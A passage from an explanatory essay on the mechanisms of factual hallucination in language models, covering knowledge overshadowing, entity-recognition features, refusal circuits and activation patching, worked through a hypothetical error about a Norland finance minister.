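A value of 1 means the model gives the common answer as often for the finance minister's rare name as for the prime ministers' names, and 0 means it never gives that answer for the rare name.

In many of their training runs the ratio rose to nearly 1 early on and later fell to 0. So overshadowing was a phase that the models passed through. Three factors changed its timing:

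- When the common answer had more names behind it, overshadowing began earlier, but it also ended sooner.
- Larger models followed the same pattern, with an earlier start and a faster recovery.
- A larger dataset brought an earlier start and a slower recovery.

The more dominant association was easier to overcome, which seems odd, but Huang and colleagues explain it by the design of their experiment. They held the total number of tokens fixed, so bigger groups meant fewer groups, and each group had only one rare fact. By the lengths they give, 2.6 million tokens would hold roughly 72,000 rare facts with 5 common names per group, but only about 4,300 with 100. The model trained on the bigger groups therefore had far fewer exceptions to learn. The result mixes the effect of popularity with the effect of having fewer rare facts, so it doesn't show that popularity itself makes an association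 easier to overcome.

The result for dataset size also needs careful interpretation, because Huang and colleagues measured time in passes through the data. A pass through a larger dataset contains more training updates, so a start after fewer passes may still come after as many updates or more.

Huang and colleagues explain the phase by changes in what makes up the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. At first the common statements account for most of the loss, so training mainly improves the model's predictions of those, and the model applies the common answer to everyone. Once the model has learned the common statements, the rare ones make up more of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the exceptions. In models of every size they compared, they found that the rare statements' share of the loss rose before overshadowing declined.

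*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports a simpler relationship, in which the rate of such errors rises in proportion to the logarithm of the common fact's relative popularity and also with the logarithm of model size. The paper includes a check on OLMo, an open model whose training corpus is public, so popularity can be measured in the text the model learned from. The two papers seem to disagree about size, since Huang and colleagues found that larger models recover faster. They may both be right, because larger models also begin to overshadow earlier. A comparison partway through training could therefore find more errors in the larger model, while a comparison at the end could find fewer.

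Huang and colleagues argue that today's models don't complete the recovery, because their training data contains so many rare facts that training never corrects the models' recall of all of them. This is plausible for a fact such as the name of a small country's finance minister, but the experiments did not test it, because they used random tokens and models of at most 2.8 billion parameters.

They also identified the circuit for each background by comparing a prompt with the rare name to one with a common name and keeping the connections that most affected the model's preference for the right answer. They then looked for attention heads that gave the name more than 20% of their attention, which would be its share if attention were split evenly across the five tokens. Such heads appeared in the circuit when overshadowing declined during training, and some of them disappeared when it grew.

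In one traced circuit, the common answer ranked above the right one until layer 5. There, a head that attended strongly to the name passed information to the next MLP layer. The logit for the right answer rose, the logit for the common answer began to grow more slowly, and the ranks reversed.

On this account, overshadowing occurs when the model makes too little use of the name. The evidence is mostly correlational, though, because a head can attend to a token without affecting the answer. Huang and colleagues did intervene on a fine-tuned model with 410 million parameters, removing connections until the remaining circuit gave the right answer on selected prompts. But they searched for the number of connections that most favoured that answer, and they didn't report how often the method corrected answers on a larger set of prompts.

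### Facts that hold only for a time

Offices change hands, so a model may recall a fact that was true in a different year from the one in the prompt. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for attention heads that handle facts that change over time. They built circuits for prompts like "In 2004, the president of South Korea was", covering presidents, chief executives, athletes' teams and other subjects, mainly for the years 1999, 2004 and 2009. They also built circuits for facts that don't change, such as the value of a Roman numeral.

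A few attention heads appeared in almost all the circuits for time-specific facts and in none of the other circuits. Llama-2 had two, in layers 15 and 18, and the other two models had one each. The heads attended strongly to the year and to the subject after it. They also responded when the prompt described the year indirectly, as the year Athens hosted the Summer Olympics.

To test whether the heads matter, Park and colleagues set their output to zero:

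| Model | Time-specific facts (probability) | Unchanging facts (probability) | General questions (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

Switching off these heads reduced recall almost exclusively for time-specific facts, which is good evidence that the heads help the model use the date. Without them, Llama-2 often ranked a president from another year above the correct one. But Llama-2 still kept about 86% of its original score on time-specific facts, and Phi-3-mini kept about 73%, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the choice of year.

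Wrong-year answers were most common around changes of office, such as between 2002 and 2003 for South Korea. Some of these errors may come from the prompt, since Roh Moo-hyun succeeded Kim Dae-jung in February 2003 and "In 2003, the president of South Korea was" therefore has two true answers.

Changing the date in the prompt should affect an error of this kind. But Keller never led the government, so the answer could not have come from another period of Keller's career. Also, the circuits for presidents go from a country and a year to a person, and a model might use different circuits to go from a person to an office.

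### When the prompt competes with memory

A model also draws on the words around the subject, which can lead it to the wrong answer. In the example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* where the model replaces Elon Ganor with Elon Musk, the prompt describes a photo artist and technology entrepreneur who founded several companies. Most of this description also fits Musk, and training text pairs Musk with such phrases far more often, so the details that should have identified Ganor made Musk more likely.

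The paper follows this competition through the layers with a score based on the logit lens. At each layer, it lists the words that best match the vector at the last position and calculates how much of the match belongs to words that suit the context. In one prompt, "river" should settle the meaning of "bank", but the model Qwen3-0.6B ends up with the financial meaning. Words about rivers still dominate at layer 15, but words about money dominate at layers 23 and 27.

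The paper uses this score to define a "commitment layer", after which the model has "effectively locked into" the wrong interpretation. This is the first layer, after the score has dropped below 0.8, from which the score stays low until the end. The evidence doesn't show that the hallucination is irreversible from that point on, because any prompt where a later layer reversed the error would have no commitment layer.

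To test whether an error is irreversible, one could take the vector from a run that ends in the right answer and patch it in after the commitment layer. At the last layer this must restore the right answer, because the model computes its next token from that vector, so no error is strictly irreversible. It would be more useful to measure how often a model recovers without patching after it starts to favor the wrong meaning. Huang and colleagues traced a circuit with a late reversal, although in a model trained on random tokens.

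The paper reports a strong correlation (−0.86) between the score at the final layer and the error rate. But the final layer comes immediately before the output, so a strong correlation there is unsurprising and is only weak evidence of when the error became likely. The four models tested had between 135 million and 1 billion parameters, and the main tests used deliberately ambiguous prompts.

The test for the Keller error is to state the right answer first: "Anna Keller was Norland's finance minister. In Norland, Anna Keller served as". If the model still gives "prime" a higher probability than "finance", the association is strong enough to override the prompt. The original prompt mentions neither office and doesn't otherwise describe Keller, so "Norland" and "served as" are the only words besides the name that could influence the answer.

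### One route or several

Recent work on neurons, the individual units of an MLP layer, suggests that recall is more complicated than a single chain in which the fact enters at one place and a head picks it up at another. The standard account can easily be pictured as such a chain.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each neuron contributes to a model's output, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that models recall facts through several paths, and that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so an investigator can still make sense of the paths.

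These contributions can be as specific as a single name. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The two facts are otherwise unrelated, so a description of the texts that activate the neuron would miss what they have in common.

The finding is compatible with enrichment and extraction as general stages, but it makes it harder to attribute an error to a single faulty component. If several paths carry "finance" to the last position, one weak head wouldn't be enough to lose it. Any one fact might also have several different paths that don't show up in the averages Yu and colleagues report over thousands of queries.

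Other research does find small groups of neurons with large effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through individual neurons and found small sets that carry out a single step, such as going from a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's output. The two results may be compatible, because redirecting a step that the rest of the answer depends on could take fewer changes than blocking every path to a fact.

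Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found something similar for language in general. In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. A minority of neurons therefore accounts for most of the model's predictive performance on any given text, but that minority is still large in a model of this size, and the experiment didn't test facts separately.

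The signal that an answer is false may be spread across many neurons too. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, set out to compare the neurons that seemed most informative with random groups of neurons. It concludes that a small set of special neurons should not be expected to detect a hallucination on its own.

The number of neurons an investigator would have to change probably depends on how close the logits of the two answers are. If each relevant neuron shifted the logit difference by 0.1 and the right answer led by 6, about 60 neurons would have to change before the model got the fact wrong. The Keller error has a logit difference of only +1.2, so changing about 12 would be enough to correct it. Real neurons differ in strength and affect one another, but it should still be easier to correct a narrow error than to make the model get a fact wrong when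 the right answer leads by a wide margin.

### Does overshadowing fit the Keller error?

Overshadowing fits the prompt test results better than the other failures do. Keller and Lund receive almost the same score, the wrong answer depends on the country's name, and "finance" ranks first when the prompt names Europe instead of the country. But because Keller and Lund were both finance ministers, comparing them can't show how much either name pushes the model towards "finance".

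An invented name can, because the gap between the invented person's score and Keller's estimates what the model's knowledge of Keller contributes. Keller scored +1.2 with "In Norland" and −0.8 with "In Europe". Three explanations predict different scores for the invented name:

| Explanation | "In Norland" | "In Europe" | How far Keller's name lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Finance" reaches the answer but "prime" outweighs it | about +3.0 | about +1.0 | 1.8 in both |
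| "Norland" stops the model from using the name | about +1.4 | about +1.0 | 0.2 in Norland, 1.8 in Europe |
| The model never stored Keller's post | about +1.2 | about −0.8 | 0 in both |

The first two rows are forms of overshadowing. In the first, the country and the name contribute through separate paths, and the country contributes more. This would fit the several paths that Shone and Dunlap describe. The second is closer to the circuits in PhantomCircuit, where overshadowing grew as attention to the name fell. In the third, the model answers "finance" for anyone "in Europe".

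The pattern matters more than the exact values. One invented name isn't enough, because it may suggest a nationality or a profession, or activate features that mark a person as unknown. The investigator should average the results over a dozen or more invented names with the same number of tokens as Keller's.

If *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* is right about popularity, the model should mistake finance ministers for prime ministers more often in countries where the training text mentions prime ministers much more than finance ministers. With an open training corpus, the investigator could count mentions of each office for 30 countries and check whether the logit difference rises with the logarithm of the ratio. If it doesn't, the cause may be something other than frequency, such as a general tendency to complete "served as" with the highest office.

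These tests don't identify the components involved. If "prime" outweighs "finance", the signal for "finance" that reaches the last position should be about as strong in the Norland prompt as in the Europe prompt. If "Norland" stops the model from using the name, that signal should be much weaker in the Norland prompt. An investigator has to look inside the model to measure this signal.

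## How a model judges whether it knows the answer

A model that can't retrieve Keller's post could reply that it doesn't know. The error therefore raises a further question: why did the model name an office at all? This is separate from why "prime" ranked above "finance", because the share of replies that are false is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{false reply}) = P(\text{model answers}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{model answers})$$

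Suppose the model answers a question about Keller's post 90 times in 100, and 60% of those answers are wrong, giving 54 false replies and 36 right ones. If the model declined half the times it now answers, false replies would fall to 27, but right ones would fall to 18. If better recall halved the error rate instead, false replies would also fall to 27, but right ones would rise to 63.

The prompt "In Norland, Anna Keller served as" reveals little about the first factor, because it is an unfinished sentence and an admission of ignorance is rarely a natural way to continue one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of the prompt's form in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", about an invented person, the model continued with "Pickleball".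 When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and named no sport.

The difference comes from training. A model first learns to continue text, and a sport is a likely continuation even when the name is unfamiliar. Developers then fine-tune the model to act as an assistant that avoids such guesses, so Lindsey and colleagues looked for the circuit that prevents them.

### A refusal that is on by default

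They used attribution graphs to form a hypothesis about this circuit, then tested it by changing the activity of features in the model itself.

Two pathways compete when the model processes the question about Batkin. Sports features raise the scores of sport names, while a group of "can't answer" features raises the score of the apology, which ends up highest. The "can't answer" features get much of their input from features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and an assistant. They also get input from "unfamiliar name" features, which respond to the tokens of Batkin's name and to a general feature for first names. Both groups therefore seem to be on by default, the "can't answer" features whenever a user asks a question and the "unfamiliar name" features whenever a name appears.

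Michael Jordan's name turns this default off. Features that represent Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". On this account, the model declines unless it has evidence that the name is known.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the account by activating and inhibiting the "known answer" features. When they activated the features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. This turned off the refusal without supplying the knowledge needed to answer. When they inhibited the features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

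Unexpectedly, activating the "unfamiliar name" features during the Jordan question wasn't enough to produce a refusal. Perhaps the features for Jordan kept suppressing the "can't answer" features, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The successful interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

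### The Karpathy case

The same circuit helps explain an error that the model made without any intervention. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

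For Batson, the "can't answer" features were active and received input from the assistant features and two features for unknown names. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active. When the researchers activated those features, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model made up an answer. The effect grew as they increased the activation.

For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though less so than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly inhibited these "known" features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually refused to answer.

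This is good evidence that the model answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, which was enough to turn off the refusal even though the model went on to give the wrong paper. The evidence about why it chose that paper is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it made a plausible guess from Karpathy's association with deep learning, but their interventions in this case only tested the refusal.

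They also assume that the model didn't know any of Karpathy's papers. The intervention can't confirm this, because it replaced a false answer with a refusal rather than a correct title. It could have helped to ask the model who wrote "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", a paper by Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li. If the model named Karpathy, that would suggest it had already learned a correct answer, and that the error was at least partly a failure of recall.

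The case shows that this kind of error can happen, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

### Features for known and unknown names

Before the work on Claude, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar features in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They collected the names of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked each model for facts about them. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

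They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features at the last token of each name. For each feature they calculated a separation score:

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of names in each group for which the feature is active. A feature could score well on players alone, so they calculated the score separately for the four types of name and chose the feature with the highest minimum score. They chose a feature for unknown names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. In the smaller Gemma model, the best features were in the middle layers, around layer 9. The known-name feature was active on "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature was active on "20 Angry Men".

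As a further check, they tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Share of songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| the unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The results are in the expected direction, but the unknown-name feature in the Gemma models didn't activate for almost half of the songs. Some titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, since a new song can share its name with an old one. Even so, an investigator shouldn't conclude that a model knows a name just because this feature is inactive.

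Ferrando and colleagues also steered the models while asking 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly in this model and not at all in Llama. So the evidence that these features can cause a refusal is stronger than the evidence that they can prevent one.

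The steering was strong here too, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector it changed, and the results could be erratic. Without steering, the smaller Gemma model answered Berlin when the researchers asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. At a strength of 400 it replied that it had found no information, but at 500 it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player.

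These features may affect recall as well as refusal. The attention heads that extract facts from a name attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature lowered this attention for known names, and strengthening the known-name feature raised it for unknown ones. In the larger Gemma model, though, the best unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

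If the model only partly recognises Keller's name, the heads that should pass on "finance" may pay it too little attention. Weak recognition would then contribute to the wrong answer, even though it should also make the model more likely to decline.

### A replication where steering made answers worse

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports a replication on a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which again found a feature that distinguishes known names from unknown ones. The feature's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known name scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, was 0.814, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe reached 0.887. A still simpler method, based on the difference between the average activity for known and unknown names, reached 0.859. The feature and the two simpler methods were statistically indistinguishable, so the feature's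 advantage is that a person can interpret it.

Steering with this feature had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched what it knew. Vicentino then switched off 200 features together, about 0.3% of the autoencoder's dictionary. This changed the model's behaviour by four to eight standard deviations more than switching off random sets of the same size. It also made answers about known names less accurate, so it was not the way to control refusals that it first appeared to be. When Vicentino had another model grade those answers, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and right answers had fallen from 8% to 0%.

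The random comparison showed that these features matter, but not that changing them is useful. Counting only refusals would have missed the damage. The model also originally answered only 8% of questions about "known" names correctly. Either the questions were very hard or the grading very strict, or the "known" label requires much less than being able to answer a question about the person.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

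*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) found a large gap between whether Polish language models recognize a person and whether they answer correctly about that person. It tested four Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on famous, obscure and invented names. In every model, linear probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. But the smallest model gave consistently correct answers about none of 42 famous athletes, and the largest about only 19. More lenient grading raised these numbers to 6 and 33.

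Brzezinka found only two refusals and one hedged answer in the models' 2,520 answers about athletes. The models contained the information needed to decline questions about invented athletes, but it had almost no effect on what they wrote.

A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), compared models from four families. Only Gemma-4-12B refused to answer any questions. The models from the other three families never refused in 1,600 answers each, although probes could distinguish real from invented names in all of them. Gemma refused 52–64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for real cities. Its refusals must depend on the kind of question as well as on how familiar the name is.

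Steering Gemma along a direction for familiarity greatly changed how often it refused to answer. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%, and steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero. When steered towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about. The test used only 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka had calculated the direction from those same athletes. Random directions of equal strength mostly produced garbled text, so they are a weak comparison.

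Even a model that uses its recognition of names may miss an error like Keller's. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations based on learned associations from those that are not. The first kind looks much like correct recall in the model's internal activity, because the model retrieves a strong association in both cases. If "Norland" and "served as" lead to "prime minister" through overshadowing, the Keller error is of the first kind, and a check for whether the model is retrieving an association would not catch it.

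Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that predicts whether a particular answer will be wrong. It is active just before the model answers, and in ordinary text it responds to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. In a chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, it distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. That is better than guessing, but the feature would still miss many errors.

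### Measuring whether the model answers

The logit difference between "prime" and "finance" can't measure a model's tendency to decline, because both tokens begin an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, use a second score for this:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{decline}}$$

Here $z_{\text{decline}}$ is the highest logit among tokens that typically begin a refusal, and $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest among all other tokens. A positive score means the model favours answering. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the score matched whether the model answered or declined in 97.6% of cases. Investigators should build the list of refusal tokens for each model they study, because a token such as "I" can begin either "I don't know" or "I believe Keller was prime minister".

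On questions with no available answer, the score was still positive 27% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of attention heads and MLP layers. Components that favour answering tended to come earlier in the model than those that favour declining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision.

This seems to be the opposite of what happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is on by default and recognition turns it off. The two accounts may describe different situations. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude about named people, while two of the three datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used test whether a supplied text contains the answer. The studies also used different models and methods, so it is too early to assume that every model has Claude's default.

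Nguyen and colleagues also amplified, by up to three times, the components that favour declining to answer. The models then answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but declined 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%. Making a model more cautious this way is a poor remedy if it already has the right answer.

### Telling a failed check from failed recall

An error can come from a failed knowledge check, in which the model lacks the fact and answers anyway, or from failed recall, in which it has the fact but states something else. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that the second kind of error is common across models and datasets. They also found that different models hallucinate on different questions, so the investigator has to run the tests on the model that made the error.

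For Keller, the investigator should replace the unfinished sentence with a question, such as "What post did Anna Keller hold in the government of Norland?" Three tests then help to show whether the model has the fact:

| Test | If the model lacks the fact | If recall fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question at least ten times without adding hints | "Finance minister" appears no more often than guessing would produce it | "Finance minister" appears more often than that |
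| Ask for the office of a dozen invented ministers and require a guess | The guesses resemble the answers for Keller | "Finance minister" is more common for Keller |
| Ask who was Norland's finance minister while Keller held the post | The model declines or names someone else | The model may answer "Anna Keller" |

The questions about invented ministers measure how often the model guesses a post, and the results from the rewordings should be compared with that rate. If the model answers "finance minister" for 10% of invented names but for Keller in 40% of rewordings, it has probably learned something about Keller's post. The last test reverses the question, so it is useful mainly when the model answers correctly.

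Adding "If you aren't sure, reply 'unknown'" to the prompt is less informative, because it may make the model decline more questions of every kind, including those it would have answered correctly. An investigator who tries it can ask the same question about Berg, who really was prime minister, to see how much of the change is general caution.

Other tests can show why the model didn't decline, but they should change only the part of the question that affects whether the model knows the answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses pairs of questions that differ in this way, for example asking who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. Directions calculated from these pairs changed refusals in Qwen3-4B more than directions from unrelated sets of questions. Itai and colleagues also found that the directions for unknown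 names, ambiguous questions and harmful requests partly overlap. The investigator should therefore read the refusals, since a model might decline a question about Keller to protect privacy rather than because it doesn't know the answer.

One pair replaces Keller with an invented minister, this time without requiring a guess. Another keeps Keller but asks for something the model can't have learned, such as the name of Keller's first piano teacher, which no published source gives. The two results together suggest what the model's refusals depend on:

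- If the model declines for the invented minister but makes up a piano teacher for Keller, recognising the name is probably enough to turn off the refusal, as in the Karpathy case.
- If it answers both questions, it may have no effective check on questions about people, like the Bielik models. The mention of Norland could also be enough to make it answer.
- If it declines both, its refusals depend on more than the name. It probably has some association with Keller's post in particular, though that association could be the false one.

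Suppose the first pattern appears, and "finance minister" is also much more common for Keller than for the invented ministers. Then the model answered because it recognized Keller, but an error in recall made the answer wrong. The check let through a question that the model had the knowledge to answer, so training the model to decline such questions would remove the false statement without producing the true one.

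If "finance minister" is no more common for Keller than for the invented ministers, even when "In Europe" replaces "In Norland", the model probably never stored Keller's post. If so, better recall couldn't correct the error, and the model would have to decline the question or learn the fact.

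## Locating the components behind a wrong answer

The prompt tests are consistent with two explanations of the Keller error. A signal for "finance" may reach the last position but be too weak to overcome the model's tendency towards "prime", or "Norland" may stop the model from using Keller's name. An investigator with access to the model's internals can look for the components that make it answer the two prompts differently.

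The search starts with a minimal pair of prompts. The error run uses "In Norland, Anna Keller served as" and scores +1.2, while the reference run uses "In Europe, Anna Keller served as" and scores −0.8. The investigator runs both prompts and saves the output of every attention head and MLP layer at every token position.

Matching token counts matter here because values are copied by position. If the model splits "Norland" into two tokens but keeps "Europe" whole, "Keller" is the sixth token in the first run and the fifth in the second. Copying the sixth position from the second run to the first would then put a value for "served" where the value for "Keller" belongs. The investigator can avoid this by choosing a region whose name also has two tokens. The investigator can ignore "In", because the model reads from left to right and its values there are the same in both runs.

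The choice of pair limits what the search can find. If a component pushes equally towards "prime" in both runs, perhaps in response to "served as", it doesn't contribute to the difference between them and the search misses it. To find that component, we would need a pair in which "served as" changes instead. Keller and Lund would be a poor pair because their scores in Norland differ by only 0.1, so there is almost nothing to trace.

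### Reading the prediction at each layer

The logit lens, which Yu and colleagues used to look for the right answer at the subject's name, is a cheap way to begin. For the Keller error, the investigator takes the vector at "as" after each layer, applies the model's final output step to it, and subtracts the logit for "finance" from the logit for "prime". In a model with 32 layers, the results might be:

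| After layer | "In Norland" | "In Europe" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| 16 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 20 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 24 | +0.9 | −0.9 | 1.8 |
| 32 | +1.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 |

Most of the gap appears between layers 20 and 24, so those layers are the first place to look. "Finance" also leads in the Norland run after layers 16 and 20, which suggests the model had begun to favour the right office before something reversed this.

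Both readings are provisional. The output step normally takes vectors from the last layer, and earlier layers may hold information in a form that it can't decode. A gap of zero after layer 8 therefore doesn't show that the two runs were alike there. The lens also reads values without changing them, so it can't show which of them caused the answer.

### Copying values from one run to the other

Activation patching tests for causes by changing one internal value at a time:

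1. Run the reference prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run the error prompt, but replace one value, such as the output of one attention head at "as", with the saved value from the reference run.
3. Let the later layers compute from the changed value as usual, and read the new score.
4. Undo the change and repeat with the next component.

The usual measure is recovery, the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

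$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{error score} - \text{patched score}}{\text{error score} - \text{reference score}}$$

Suppose that patching one head in layer 22 moves the score from +1.2 to −0.3. The recovery is

$$\frac{1.2 - (-0.3)}{1.2 - (-0.8)} = \frac{1.5}{2.0} = 0.75$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it brought the score all the way to the reference. A negative recovery means the patch made the error worse. At a score of −0.3, "finance" is about 1.35 times as probable as "prime", so this patch also changes the answer.

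Recoveries from different components don't have to add up to 1. A second head might have a recovery of 0.5 when patched alone, because both heads act through the same later layer and patching either one can change what that layer does.

Patching in the opposite direction can reveal components that the first search misses. Suppose two heads each push towards "prime" strongly enough to cause the error alone. Replacing either one in the Norland run changes little because the other still causes the error, so both have low recovery. But copying either head's Norland value into the Europe run would produce the error. If the error instead requires both heads, replacing either one repairs the Norland run, but copying only one head's Norland value into the Europe run doesn't produce the error.

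Before testing individual heads, the investigator can patch the whole residual stream vector at one position after one layer. This shows where the information that separates the two runs is at each stage:

| Vector patched after layer | Recovery at "Norland" | Recovery at "Keller" | Recovery at "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
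| 24 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 32 (final) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The experiment's setup fixes the results in the top and bottom rows, because only the country's name differs at the input and only the vector at "as" determines the next token at the end. The informative rows are the ones between them, where most of the effect stays at "Norland" until layer 20 and then moves to "as". Only a little passes through Keller's name, so the country seems to act mainly on the last position rather than by changing what the model retrieves about Keller.

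### Why the head is not where the false fact is stored

The false fact about Keller may originate in layers before the head with a recovery of 0.75. An attention head moves information between positions, so what this one writes at "as" depends on what earlier layers wrote at the positions it reads from. The MLP layers at "Norland", for example, might add an association with prime ministers, which the head then copies. Patching those layers could give a similar recovery, because they lie earlier on the same route.

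The comparison with Lund also suggested that the model has no false fact about Keller. The head might work normally in both runs, carrying "finance" from Keller's name in the Europe run and reading from the country's name in the Norland run. Patching replaces the head's entire output, so the recovery would be 0.75 under either explanation.

The investigator can separate these possibilities by patching parts of the head. In their survey of interpretability methods, Zhang and colleagues describe two parts of a head. One determines which positions the head attends to, and the other determines what it transmits from them. Suppose copying only the attention pattern from the Europe run lowers the score from +1.2 to 0, a recovery of 0.6, while copying only the transmitted content gives a recovery of 0.1. Most of the effect would then come from where the head attends. If the head also attends much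 less to "Keller" in the Norland run, this would support the explanation that "Norland" stops the model from using the name. If the content mattered more, the investigator would look at what the earlier layers wrote at "Norland".

### Adding noise instead of changing a word

When no good minimal pair exists, causal tracing is an alternative. It uses noise instead of a reference prompt, then restores the original values one at a time. Meng and colleagues used it to study correct recall.

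When the same procedure is applied directly to the Keller error, it finds the components that support the wrong answer, because the original run is wrong. For example, the investigator might lower the score from +1.2 to −0.2 by adding noise at "Norland", then raise it to +0.5 by restoring one MLP layer's output, which recovers half of the lost 1.4. To find the components that support the right answer, the investigator needs noise that happens to favour "finance", which is why Yu and colleagues kept only noise samples that shifted the model towards the right answer.

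Adding noise requires no second prompt, but a noisy vector may be unlike any vector that real text produces, so the later layers may respond in ways they never would to an ordinary country name. The result also depends on the amount of noise and varies between random draws. For Keller, "In Europe" is the better choice because both runs use real words.

### Following a single connection

Ordinary patching measures a component's total effect, including everything that it changes in later layers. Path patching measures its effect through one connection. Suppose that an MLP layer at "Norland" and the head in layer 22 both have high recoveries. To test whether the layer acts through that head, the investigator does the following:

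1. In the Norland run, calculate what the head's input would be if this MLP layer's contribution came from the Europe run and every other contribution stayed as it was.
2. Let the head compute its output from that altered input.
3. Insert this output into an otherwise unchanged Norland run, and read the score after the later layers.

If the MLP layer has a recovery of 0.7 in ordinary patching and 0.6 through this connection, most of its effect passes through the head. If the recovery through the connection is only 0.1, the two components mostly belong to different routes. The MLP layer might instead affect the output through Keller's name.

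Path patching takes a lot of compute if the investigator tries every connection. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,056 heads and MLP layers, which form more than half a million pairs even before token positions are considered. The investigator should therefore use ordinary patching first to reduce the candidates to a few dozen.

### Estimating many patches at once

Even ordinary patching takes one run per component and position. For the six tokens from "Norland" to "as", that is about 6,300 runs, and testing every neuron in such a model would take millions. A gradient gives an approximate answer for all of them together. It measures how much the score would change if a value changed by a tiny amount, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every value. The estimated effect of a patch is

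$$\text{effect} \approx (\text{reference activation} - \text{error activation}) \cdot \text{gradient}$$

Suppose the head's output has only two numbers, (2.0, 0.5) in the Europe run and (0.5, 1.0) in the Norland run. The difference is (1.5, −0.5). If the gradient of the score in the Norland run is (−0.6, 0.4), the estimated change in the score is 1.5 × (−0.6) + (−0.5) × 0.4 = −1.1. This predicts a score of +0.1 and a recovery of 0.55, whereas the real patch gave a score of −0.3 and a recovery of 0.75.

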